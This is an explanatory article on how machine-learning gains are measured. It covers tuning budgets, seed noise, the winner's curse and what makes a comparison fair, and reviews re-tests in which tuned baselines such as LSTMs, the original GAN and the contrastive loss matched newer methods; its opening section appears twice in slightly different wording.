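# Machine learning gains that vanish under fair tuning, and how much screening ideas could save

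## How an improvement is measured and what makes a comparison fair

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The field advances largely through comparisons, in which a researcher trains one model with a new method and another with an existing method, then reports the difference in score. In a re-test, other researchers run published methods again under common conditions to see whether the gains hold. Many gains have shrunk or vanished when researchers gave the old method the same care as the new one.

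This matters for anyone who wants to know how often a new idea works. It also matters because AI systems that do research can propose ideas faster than anyone has the compute (processor time) to test them, so judging ideas before running experiments could save a lot of compute. How much it could save depends on what it means for an idea to "work", and so on how people measure an improvement.

### From a training run to a claim

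Nearly all the models in question are neural networks, which contain thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Before training starts, the researcher has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), the number of examples per step, and how strongly to hold the numbers near zero. Tuning means trying out different values for the hyperparameters. Each try is a trial, and the tuning budget is the number of trials or the compute they use.

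Chance also affects scores. A network starts from random numbers and is trained on its data in random order. The random seed, which is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seed get different scores, and the difference is usually small but occasionally large.

To compare runs, researchers hold some data back from training and pick the trial with the best validation score, which is the model's score on that data. The highest of many validation scores tends to overstate how well the chosen model performs, so careful authors also hold back a separate test set and use it only at the end.

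To show that method B beats method A, researchers usually train B under a number of settings and keep the trial with the best validation score. For A, the baseline, they do the same, use its default settings, or copy its score from an earlier paper. They then report both scores in a table, usually without the number of trials behind each. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, checked fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the winning settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

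### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Suppose a team compares its new method, B, with an equally good baseline, A. Both methods' scores across settings follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The team tries 50 settings of B and 5 of A, and reports the best score for each.

| Trials | Average height of the best score above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
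| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

B's best score is higher by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation across settings is two percentage points of accuracy, B appears to gain more than two points even though it is no better. All 55 scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Because 50 of them belong to B, it has the highest score with probability 50/55, or 91%. This probability doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed.

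The table also shows that extra tuning quickly helps less and less. Going from 5 trials to 50 adds 1.1, and going from 50 to 200 adds only 0.5. False gains are therefore largest where the baseline had almost no tuning, for instance where researchers reused a learning rate from someone else's recipe, as optimizer papers did with GPT-3's.

Dodge and colleagues proposed that authors report the whole curve instead of a single best score: the expected validation score of the best trial, as a function of the number of trials. If an author has already run some number of random trials, the curve costs no further compute. The estimate for a budget of n trials is

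$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V^*_n]=\sum_v v\left(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right)$$

where V is the score of one random trial and $\hat P(V\le v)$ is the share of the finished trials that scored v or less. Raising that share to the power n gives the chance that n trials all scored v or less, which is the same as the chance that the best of them did. Subtracting the corresponding chance for scores strictly below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v, and the sum is an ordinary average.

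The curves of two methods can cross, so which one is better may depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues gave 50 trials each to logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network on a task of sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score up to about 10 trials, but the network did beyond that and finished ahead by 40.5% to 39.8%. In another case, earlier researchers had published a recommendation to freeze a certain set of pretrained word representations, having found that this worked better than training them further. Dodge and colleagues found the same with a budget of between six hours and a day, but with ten days they found that further training worked better.

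*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) makes the same proposal for optimizers, the rules that turn errors into adjustments during training, and counts the budget in random-search trials. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the original formula gives estimates that are too low on average, and derived an unbiased one. This flaw does not weaken the case for reporting the curve.

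### The noise floor

Some of the spread in scores that the example above attributed to the settings comes from the random seed. The noise floor is the spread in scores when only the seed changes. Researchers have to repeat the runs to tell a gain smaller than this from chance.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek. They saw little change in accuracy and spent several weeks building five more training datasets to fix the problem. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every data or recipe effect they had been interpreting. The usual error bar for a benchmark of that size, ±3.4 points, accounts only for the random choice of test questions, not for differences between training runs.

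How many seeds would have been enough? For a true difference Δ and a seed standard deviation σ, the standard calculation gives

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method, if the researcher wants a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With σ at 4.4 points, their largest effect (6.3 points) needed about 11 seeds per method, and an effect of 3.2 points needed about 40. Halving the difference quadruples the bill. They could afford neither. Their σ is itself shaky, since it rests on three runs, one of which collapsed; they read the pattern less as even jitter than as an occasional failure.

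Noise floors elsewhere are often much lower:

- Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, puts the swings in benchmark accuracy at 2–4% for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), a common size for academic work. A 2% gain there may be nothing.
- Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, retrained an image classifier 128 times at each of several settings. At all but the poor settings, the standard deviation was about 0.12 percentage points of error.
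- For validation loss, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives 0.0027 for a model of 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) about 0.008 for one of 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens.

Researchers therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured in one setup applies to another. At the largest scales, repeating a run with new seeds takes too much compute, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead.

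Noise also makes the best-of-n problem worse. If half the variance among trials comes from seeds, then under the bell curve about half of the winner's lead over the average disappears when someone retrains the winning setting with a new seed. This is called the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied a similar effect in prompt tuning, where chance comes from the choice of test questions rather than the seed. The winner's score can be too high on the questions used to select it, and in their experiments scoring on separate questions sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

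### Three meanings of "fair"

Nearly everyone agrees that a comparison should be fair. People mean at least three different things by it.

In a fixed-recipe test, every method runs with the same hyperparameters. This takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and prevents favouritism in tuning, but it can hide the benefit of a good idea that needs other settings. A deeper network, for example, generally needs a different learning rate. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, would call depth the "scientific" hyperparameter here because it is the one under study, and the learning rate a "nuisance" hyperparameter because it must be tuned separately for each depth. Anything held constant is a "fixed" hyperparameter, and each of these adds a caveat to the conclusion.

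Sharing settings can hurt performance substantially. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on eight tasks and looked for the single setting that did least badly across all eight. For every optimizer, even that setting was at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best setting for that task. Those figures are for settings shared across tasks, but sharing settings across methods causes the same problem. The lecture notes *Benchmarking Optimizers* show that Adam, a widely used optimizer, could look worse than the older momentum method when researchers tuned only the learning rate of each, but not after they tuned both further. Shared settings have usually been developed around the baseline, so I expect them to put new ideas at a disadvantage more often than they favor them.

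Giving each method an **equal tuning budget** removes the head start in the table above. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as giving a method "a comparable opportunity to perform well", whatever its settings.

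## How an improvement is measured and what makes a comparison fair

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The field advances largely by comparison. Researchers who propose a method train one model with it and another with an existing method, then report the difference in score. In a re-test, researchers run published methods again under the same conditions to see whether the gains hold. Many gains have shrunk or vanished when researchers gave the old method as much care as the new one.

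How often new ideas work depends on what counts as working, and so on how people measure an improvement. This also affects how much compute (processor time) researchers could save by judging ideas before testing them. The saving could be large, because AI systems that do research can propose ideas faster than anyone has the compute to test them.

### From a training run to a claim

Nearly all the models discussed here are neural networks, which contain from thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Before training starts, the researcher has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) or the number of examples per step. Trying out values for them is called tuning, each try is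 a trial, and the tuning budget is the number of trials or the compute they use.

Chance also affects the score. The network starts from random numbers and is trained on its data in random order. Both are determined by the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually get slightly different scores, and occasionally very different ones.

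Researchers compare runs by validation score, which is a model's score on data held back from training, and use it to pick the best trial. The highest of many scores tends to overstate how well the model performs, so careful researchers also hold back a separate test set and use it only at the end.

To support a claim that method B beats method A, researchers usually train B under a number of settings and keep the trial with the best validation score. They do the same for A, the baseline, or run it at its default settings, or copy its result from an earlier paper. They put both results in a table but mostly leave out the number of trials behind each. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these papers, 74% included at least some of the winning settings, but only 10% included the number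 of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and their scores across settings follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers proposing B try 50 settings of B and 5 of the baseline, A, and report the best score for each.

| Trials | Average height of the best score above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
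| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

B "wins" by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, even though it is no better. If accuracy varies across settings with a standard deviation of two percentage points, B appears to gain more than two points. All 55 scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Since 50 of them are B's, B has the highest score with probability 50/55, or 91%, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve.

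The returns from tuning fall off quickly. Going from 5 trials to 50 adds 1.1, and going from 50 to 200 adds only 0.5. False gains are therefore largest where the baseline had almost no tuning. In some optimizer papers, for instance, the baseline used a learning rate taken from the recipe for the language model GPT-3.

Dodge and colleagues proposed that authors report a whole curve instead of a single best score: the expected validation score of the best trial, as a function of the number of trials. An author who has already run a random search can draw the curve at no further cost. The estimate for a budget of n trials is

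$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V^*_n]=\sum_v v\left(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right)$$

where V is the score of one random trial and $\hat P(V\le v)$ is the share of the finished trials that scored v or less. Raising that share to the power n gives the chance that n trials all scored v or less, which is the same as the chance that the best of them did. Subtracting the corresponding chance for scores strictly below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v, and the sum is an ordinary average.

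Which of two methods is better can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues gave 50 trials each to logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network on a task of sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score up to about 10 trials, but the network did better after that and finished ahead by 40.5% to 39.8%. Earlier work had recommended freezing a certain set of pretrained word representations rather than continuing to train them. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a budget of between six hours and a day, but the opposite conclusion with ten days.

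*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) makes a similar proposal for optimizers, the rules that adjust a model in response to its errors during training, and measures the tuning budget in random-search trials. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed that the formula for estimating the curve is biased and tends to give values that are too low. They also derived an unbiased formula, so the case for reporting the curve still holds.

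### The noise floor

The example above attributed the spread in scores to the settings, but some of it comes from the random seed. The noise floor is the spread in scores when only the seed changes. Researchers have to repeat the runs to tell a gain smaller than this from chance.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek and saw almost no change in accuracy. They spent several weeks building five more sets of training data to fix the problem before checking how much scores varied between seeds. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting. The usual error bar for a benchmark of that size, ±3.4 points, doesn't include variation between training runs, because it covers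 only the chance involved in which questions are on the test.

How many seeds would have been enough? For a true difference Δ and a seed standard deviation σ, the standard calculation gives

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method, if the researcher wants a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With σ at 4.4 points, their largest effect (6.3 points) needed about 11 seeds per method, and an effect of 3.2 points needed about 40. They could afford neither. Their σ is itself shaky, since it rests on three runs, one of which collapsed; they read the pattern less as even jitter than as an occasional failure.

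Other setups are less noisy, some much less. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that benchmark accuracy swings by 2–4% for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), a common size for academic work, so a 2% gain there may be noise. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, retrained an image classifier 128 times at each of several settings, and at all but the poor settings the standard deviation was about 0.12 percentage points of error. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) puts the noise in validation loss at 0.0027 for a model of 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts it at about 0.008 for one of 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. The noise floor measured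 in one experiment therefore can't be assumed to hold in another. At the largest scales, repeating a run with new seeds costs too much, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the scatter among the last few saved copies of the model within a single run instead.

Noise also inflates the winning score in a search. If trial scores follow a bell curve and half their variance comes from seeds, retraining the winning setting with a new seed erases about half of its lead over the average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a similar effect in prompt tuning, where the luck comes from the choice of test questions rather than the seed. The winner's score can be too high on the questions used to select it, and in their experiments, scoring the candidates on separate questions could change whether tuning appeared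 to beat the default.

### Three meanings of "fair"

A fair comparison can mean at least three different things: using the same settings for every method, giving every method the same tuning budget, or tuning every method until it stops improving.

A test of the first kind, a fixed-recipe test, takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and leaves no room for favouritism in tuning, but it can reject a good idea that needs other settings. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, has useful terms for this. If the question is whether a deeper network does better, depth is the "scientific" hyperparameter. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter because its best value generally changes with depth, so the experimenter has to tune it separately for each depth. Anything held constant is a "fixed" hyperparameter, and each one adds a caveat to the conclusion.

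Using the same settings everywhere can make results much worse. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on eight tasks, and looked for the single setting that did least badly across all eight. For every optimizer, even that setting was at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best setting for that task. This result is about sharing settings across tasks, but methods also differ in which settings suit them. The lecture notes *Benchmarking Optimizers* describe how Adam, a widely used optimizer, could look worse than the simpler momentum method because researchers tuned only the learning rate of each. Researchers have often developed the shared settings around the baseline, which biases the comparison against the new idea.

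Giving every method the same number of tuning trials removes the advantage that 50 trials have over 5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports equal tuning, saying that algorithms need "a comparable opportunity to perform well" rather than identical hyperparameters. But equal trials need not mean equal opportunity. Dahl and colleagues tuned one optimizer, AdamW, over two reasonable search ranges, one wholly inside the other. With 20 trials each, the narrow range did better on all eight tasks. On one image classifier, the typical error was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one. An established method tends to come with narrow, well-chosen ranges based on years of other people's experience, which the trial count doesn't include. Trials also differ in length: in the film-review example, a run took 39 seconds for the network and under 2 for logistic regression.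 Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be "no simple way" to make a comparison fair. Even with unequal budgets, if the method with the smaller budget wins, more tuning for it would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause might be the method, the budget or both.

Even with equal tuning budgets and search ranges, a comparison can be unfair if the two methods were tuned for different goals. Dahl and colleagues tuned an image classifier for two lengths of training, one 20% shorter than the other. The median errors were 22.7% and 22.6%, a difference that is hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds. Most published baselines were tuned for the best score, with plenty of training steps. Someone who tunes a new method for speed and compares it with such a baseline can report a speed-up that the old method would have matched if it had been trained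 for fewer steps.

Tuning each method until nothing improves comes closest to comparing methods at their best. It also takes the most compute, too much for large models, and it ignores how much tuning each method needed, so a method that needs 500 trials ranks level with one that works on the first try. Heavy searching on the same validation data also worsens the winner's curse. It is hard to know when to stop, too, though statistics can help a little. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) supplies confidence bands for the curve of score against trials, which show whether a search was long enough to support its conclusion. Those bands assume nothing about the shape of the curve, so they quickly become uninformative. In one set of examples, bands built from 48 trials were uninformative past the first 8 trials of the curve. Lourie and colleagues got much further after finding that, near the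 best settings, the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl, with seed noise of constant size on top. By fitting that shape to 48 trials, they can estimate the rest of the curve, including the best score the method could reach. They checked the shape against 1,024 runs in each of three scenarios, but the language model in one of them had just 33 million parameters.

### What 160,000 training runs show about tuning

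The most extensive evidence on how much tuning is enough comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions to take. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 such programs from recorded behaviour, using ten algorithms, 114 datasets and nearly a million GPU-hours. They ran about 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, so they could check what they would have concluded from a smaller search.

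In continuous control (simulated robots and the like), most of the gain in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stopped tuning when the scores leveled off could therefore still rank the methods wrongly. On Atari video games, by contrast, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials while the best scores kept rising. On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues also ran the original code with the original authors' settings or the closest available. Their tuned versions scored far higher, and the algorithm IQL overtook another, BCQ.

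They then compared how much scores varied across settings and across seeds. Settings produced more variation in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% after outlying settings were removed, so running more seeds cannot make up for a poor search. But these figures cover the whole search range, including many settings that nobody would publish. Among the best quarter of settings, where competing papers' results lie, the two kinds of variation were about equal. It is therefore sensible to use most of the budget to search for good settings and the rest to rerun the best ones with more seeds.

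The choice of datasets also mattered. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 from the 57 continuous-control datasets, about a quarter of the subsets had a different winner from the full set. All of these results come from fairly small models. Running 50 full-size trials isn't feasible for a large language model, so researchers have to tune on smaller copies and hope that the settings work at full size.

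### Success rates, compute-equivalent gains and screening

The success rate, or base rate, is the share of tested ideas that beat the baseline by a stated margin. It depends on the margin, the baseline and the pool of ideas, so a rate reported without all three is meaningless.

The margin required to count as an improvement affects how many worthless ideas pass. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 worthless ideas, comparing one run of each with a fresh run of the baseline. If any positive difference counts, about 50 pass. If an idea has to win by 2.8 times the seed standard deviation (two standard deviations of the difference between two runs), about 2 pass. In the Greek experiment that margin would be about 12 points, so requiring it with single runs would also have rejected nearly every real improvement.

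The choice of baseline can change the rate just as much. Omi and colleagues scored six algorithms on a scale where 0 is random action and 1 matches the behaviour in the recorded data. The algorithms averaged 0.47 with the default settings of a standard software library, 0.70 with better defaults worked out from other datasets, and 0.93 with full tuning. A new method that scored 0.80 would beat the first two baselines but not the third.

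Published ideas have already been filtered twice, because researchers pursue ideas they hope will work and publication favours positive results. Neither filter has been applied to the raw output of an automated system that writes a hundred variations on a training script. A rate measured in one of these pools is therefore weak evidence about the rate in the other.

A success rate also counts small and large gains equally. To measure size, researchers often use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If the baseline needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss and the new method needs 80, the gain is 1.25. The factor can change with the performance target and the size of the model, and any flaw in the comparison distorts it. The image classifier that stopped 20% sooner would also show a gain of 1.25, even though it used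 no new method. When a few very large gains make up much of the total, the distribution of gains has a heavy tail, and progress can be fast even if the success rate is low.

Screening means ranking or rejecting ideas before running the full experiment, by reading the proposal, predicting the result or running a small version first. It is part of the broader skill of choosing experiments well, called research taste, which is measured by how much a researcher learns per experiment. To measure how useful a screener is, we have to check its picks against experiments. If those experiments compare tuned ideas with an untuned baseline, the screener will be credited for picking ideas that only appear to work.

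## The case that most ideas fail, from tuned LSTMs, GANs and metric learning

The view that most new ideas in machine learning do nothing rests mainly on re-tests from 2017 to 2020, but the suspicion behind them is older. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) cites a 2009 analysis of document search, which concluded that the field's many reported improvements "don't add up". The later researchers had enough compute to look for the reason by tuning old methods as hard as new ones.

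### Recurrent language models

A language model predicts the next word or character of a text. In 2017 the leading ones were recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and keep a running summary. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997, has gates that control what the summary keeps and drops. By 2016 two newer designs had better published scores than the LSTM. The recurrent highway network passes its summary through several layers between one word and the next. The NAS cell (for "neural architecture search") performed best among thousands of candidates in an automated search.

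Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave all three designs the same number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They tuned the designs with Google's Vizier, a program that uses the results so far to choose the next setting. Vizier tuned the learning rate, the weight decay, the division of parameters between the word table and the rest of the network, and several kinds of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce memorization. They ran trials until the scores appeared to stop improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one four-layer LSTM.

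The scores below are perplexities, where perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Penn Treebank is a small collection of newspaper text, and Wikitext-2 is taken from Wikipedia and is about twice as large. All the models have 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier papers | Penn Treebank, re-tuned | Wikitext-2, re-tuned |
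|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last place to first, improving by 10.7 points over its earlier score, while the highway network improved by 3.2 and the NAS cell by 4.3. Melis and colleagues retrained the best models with new seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 is statistically robust, so the LSTM's lead on both datasets is larger than the noise.

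Earlier papers had taken settings tuned for Penn Treebank and used them on Wikitext-2. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM of 24 million parameters, it scored 76.3, slightly worse than the highway network. Tuning it on Wikitext-2 itself lowered its score to 65.9. This 10.4-point improvement from tuning is larger than the gap between any two of the designs.

On a third dataset, enwik8, 100 million characters of Wikipedia, the LSTM and the highway network tied at 1.30 bits per character (lower is better). The highway network had scored 1.27 in its original paper, but it had trained for about ten times as long. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, later trained a plain LSTM of about the same size for longer than Melis and colleagues had. It reached 1.232, beating both the highway network and a newer recurrent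 design that scored 1.245.

Melis and colleagues say they can't rule out that the setup favoured LSTMs. They think it more likely that the highway network had less to gain from further tuning because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, as inventors nearly always do.

The winning model added two newer ideas to the LSTM of 1997. It used a single table of word vectors for both input and output, and a form of dropout that switches off the same parts of the summary at every step. Both ideas were about as new as the highway network. Without the shared table, the 24-million-parameter LSTM got worse by 4.9 points on Penn Treebank, and without that form of dropout it got worse by 6.2. So neither of the two new architectures worked, but if we also count these two changes, two out of four new ideas did.

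### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes images by training two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell these images from real ones. After the first GAN paper in 2014, researchers proposed many variants, often with a different loss function.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven of these loss functions, two of them from the original paper. They used nearly the same network for each and tested them on four standard image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). For each GAN and dataset, they tried 100 random settings from wide ranges, then retrained the best one 50 times with different seeds. They also ran a smaller search, with 50 settings from narrower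 ranges chosen using the clothing results. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on one graphics processor.

Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which runs real and generated images through a pretrained classifier and compares the statistics of its internal responses. Lower is better. These are the averages for four of the seven:

| GAN | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
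|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any newer GAN consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. They concluded that most of the GANs could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that a worse method with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. They suggested that improvements could come more from extra compute and tuning than from changes to the algorithm.

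I think their numbers support a weaker conclusion, that none of the seven models was best overall. On faces, the gradient-penalty version beat the original by 30.0 to 55.0, with standard deviations across seeds of only 1.0 and 3.3. The plain Wasserstein GAN did at least as well as the original on all four datasets, although its lead on digits was negligible. But the gradient-penalty version, the best of the seven on faces, was the worst on digits, so whether a paper about it looked impressive would have depended on which of those two datasets it reported.

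Lucic and colleagues also warn that they used one architecture and fairly simple images, and that larger networks on harder data might show bigger differences between the methods. *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark and software library covering 30 GANs, later reported differences between the leading designs. For example, StyleGAN2 tended to make more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN. The paper also listed common practices that still made GAN evaluations unfair.

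### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. Image search and face verification use it. Much of the research concerns the loss function. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls the embeddings of matching images together and pushes those of other pairs apart. The triplet loss, from the same year, trains the network to place each image closer to a match than to a non-match.

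By 2019, papers routinely claimed large improvements over both. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined how those papers had measured their gains and found several problems.

Comparisons between metric-learning methods can be unfair when the methods start from different pretrained networks, called backbones. On a dataset of bird photographs, before any metric learning, an image's nearest neighbour was of the same species 41.1% of the time with the backbone GoogleNet, 48.7% with ResNet50 and 51.1% with BN-Inception. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared itself with methods that used GoogleNet, which gave it a 7.6-point head start. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the backbone during training. Its authors noted in the code that this added 2 points on the bird dataset, but they didn't mention it in the paper.

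Most papers tuned on their test data. They trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half, with no validation set. They then reported the highest test accuracy from checks made at intervals during training, which inflated the test scores through the winner's curse.

**Weak metrics.** The usual score, Recall@1, depends only on whether the nearest image is a match. If a search should find ten matching images and only the first result is right, it still scores 100%. Another common score, normalized mutual information, tends to be high when there are many classes, so networks with random weights scored between 73 and 81 on a dataset of online products. Musgrave and colleagues used a stricter score that also considers the other results and their order. It gives the search in the example 10%.

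Many papers had copied their baseline scores for the two old losses instead of running the losses themselves. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of these scores to what seems to be a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available pairs and triplets. It also set the triplet loss's main hyperparameter to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1.

"A Metric Learning Reality Check" compared 13 losses on datasets of birds, cars and online products, and also tested a version of one loss that picks out informative pairs. Every loss used the same backbone, embedding size and image cropping, and got 50 rounds of automated tuning. To score each setting, the researchers split the training classes into four parts, trained on three and validated on the fourth, holding out each part in turn. They then trained ten times with the best settings and averaged the results.

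The table compares the claims with the new measurements. I calculated the last three columns from the new results, using the share of images whose nearest neighbour is a match. For each dataset I used whichever newer loss did best on the test data, so if anything these numbers overstate how well the new ideas did.

| Relative gain over | Claimed in many papers | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
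| Contrastive loss (2006) | more than 100% | −0.6% | +4.6% | +4.2% |
| Triplet loss (2006) | nearly 50% | +5.4% | +8.1% | +4.9% |

On the birds dataset, no newer loss beat the contrastive loss on this measure. The gains on the other two datasets were small but probably real. On cars, for example, the best newer loss scored 85.5% (±0.2) and the contrastive loss 81.8% (±0.4). The best losses on cars and products, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face-recognition research, and metric-learning papers had consistently omitted them from comparisons.

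The re-test had its own fixed settings, and at least one of them affected the ranking. With 32 images per training step, a 2019 loss called FastAP came last on the bird images. When Musgrave and colleagues raised the number to 256, FastAP did as well as the rest.

### Recommenders, domain generalization and pruning

Recommender systems rank items such as films or products for each user, often from records of what other users chose. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined all 18 long papers on neural recommenders that met their criteria at four conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce only 7. For those 7, they kept the original papers' settings and tried 35 settings for each of several simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users liked.

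The simple methods often beat 6 of the 7 neural methods. On the Epinions dataset, for example, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The seventh neural method beat the simple baselines by 10–20%, but its advantage over a linear model from 2011 was much smaller, and on one of the two measures it had none.

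In an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined 26 papers and could reproduce 12. Only one of the 12 neural methods clearly outperformed all the non-neural baselines, and only on one dataset.

These comparisons are biased in the other direction, against the neural methods, because each one had to beat several baselines. If a neural method and four baselines were equally good, one of the baselines would come first 80% of the time. The results are therefore better evidence that the neural methods brought no clear improvement than that the old methods were superior.

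Domain generalization means making a model work on a kind of data it never saw in training, such as recognizing objects in cartoons after training on photographs and paintings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training data. They used seven datasets and tried 20 random settings per method for each test. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

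Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the specialized methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing the best settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of them.

Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four common datasets, but this comparison was unequal because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mostly used a larger network and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than earlier papers had. They say this result "does not refute prior work", since the competing methods might benefit from the same upgrades.

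One of the specialized methods, invariant risk minimization, could beat ordinary training on a dataset of coloured digits, but only with settings that nobody had a legitimate way to find. The method looks for clues that work the same way in every set of training data, and in this dataset colour is a misleading clue to the answer. It scored 51.8%, against 52.0% for ordinary training. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the test domain, which a real user would not have, it scored 70.2% against 58.5%.

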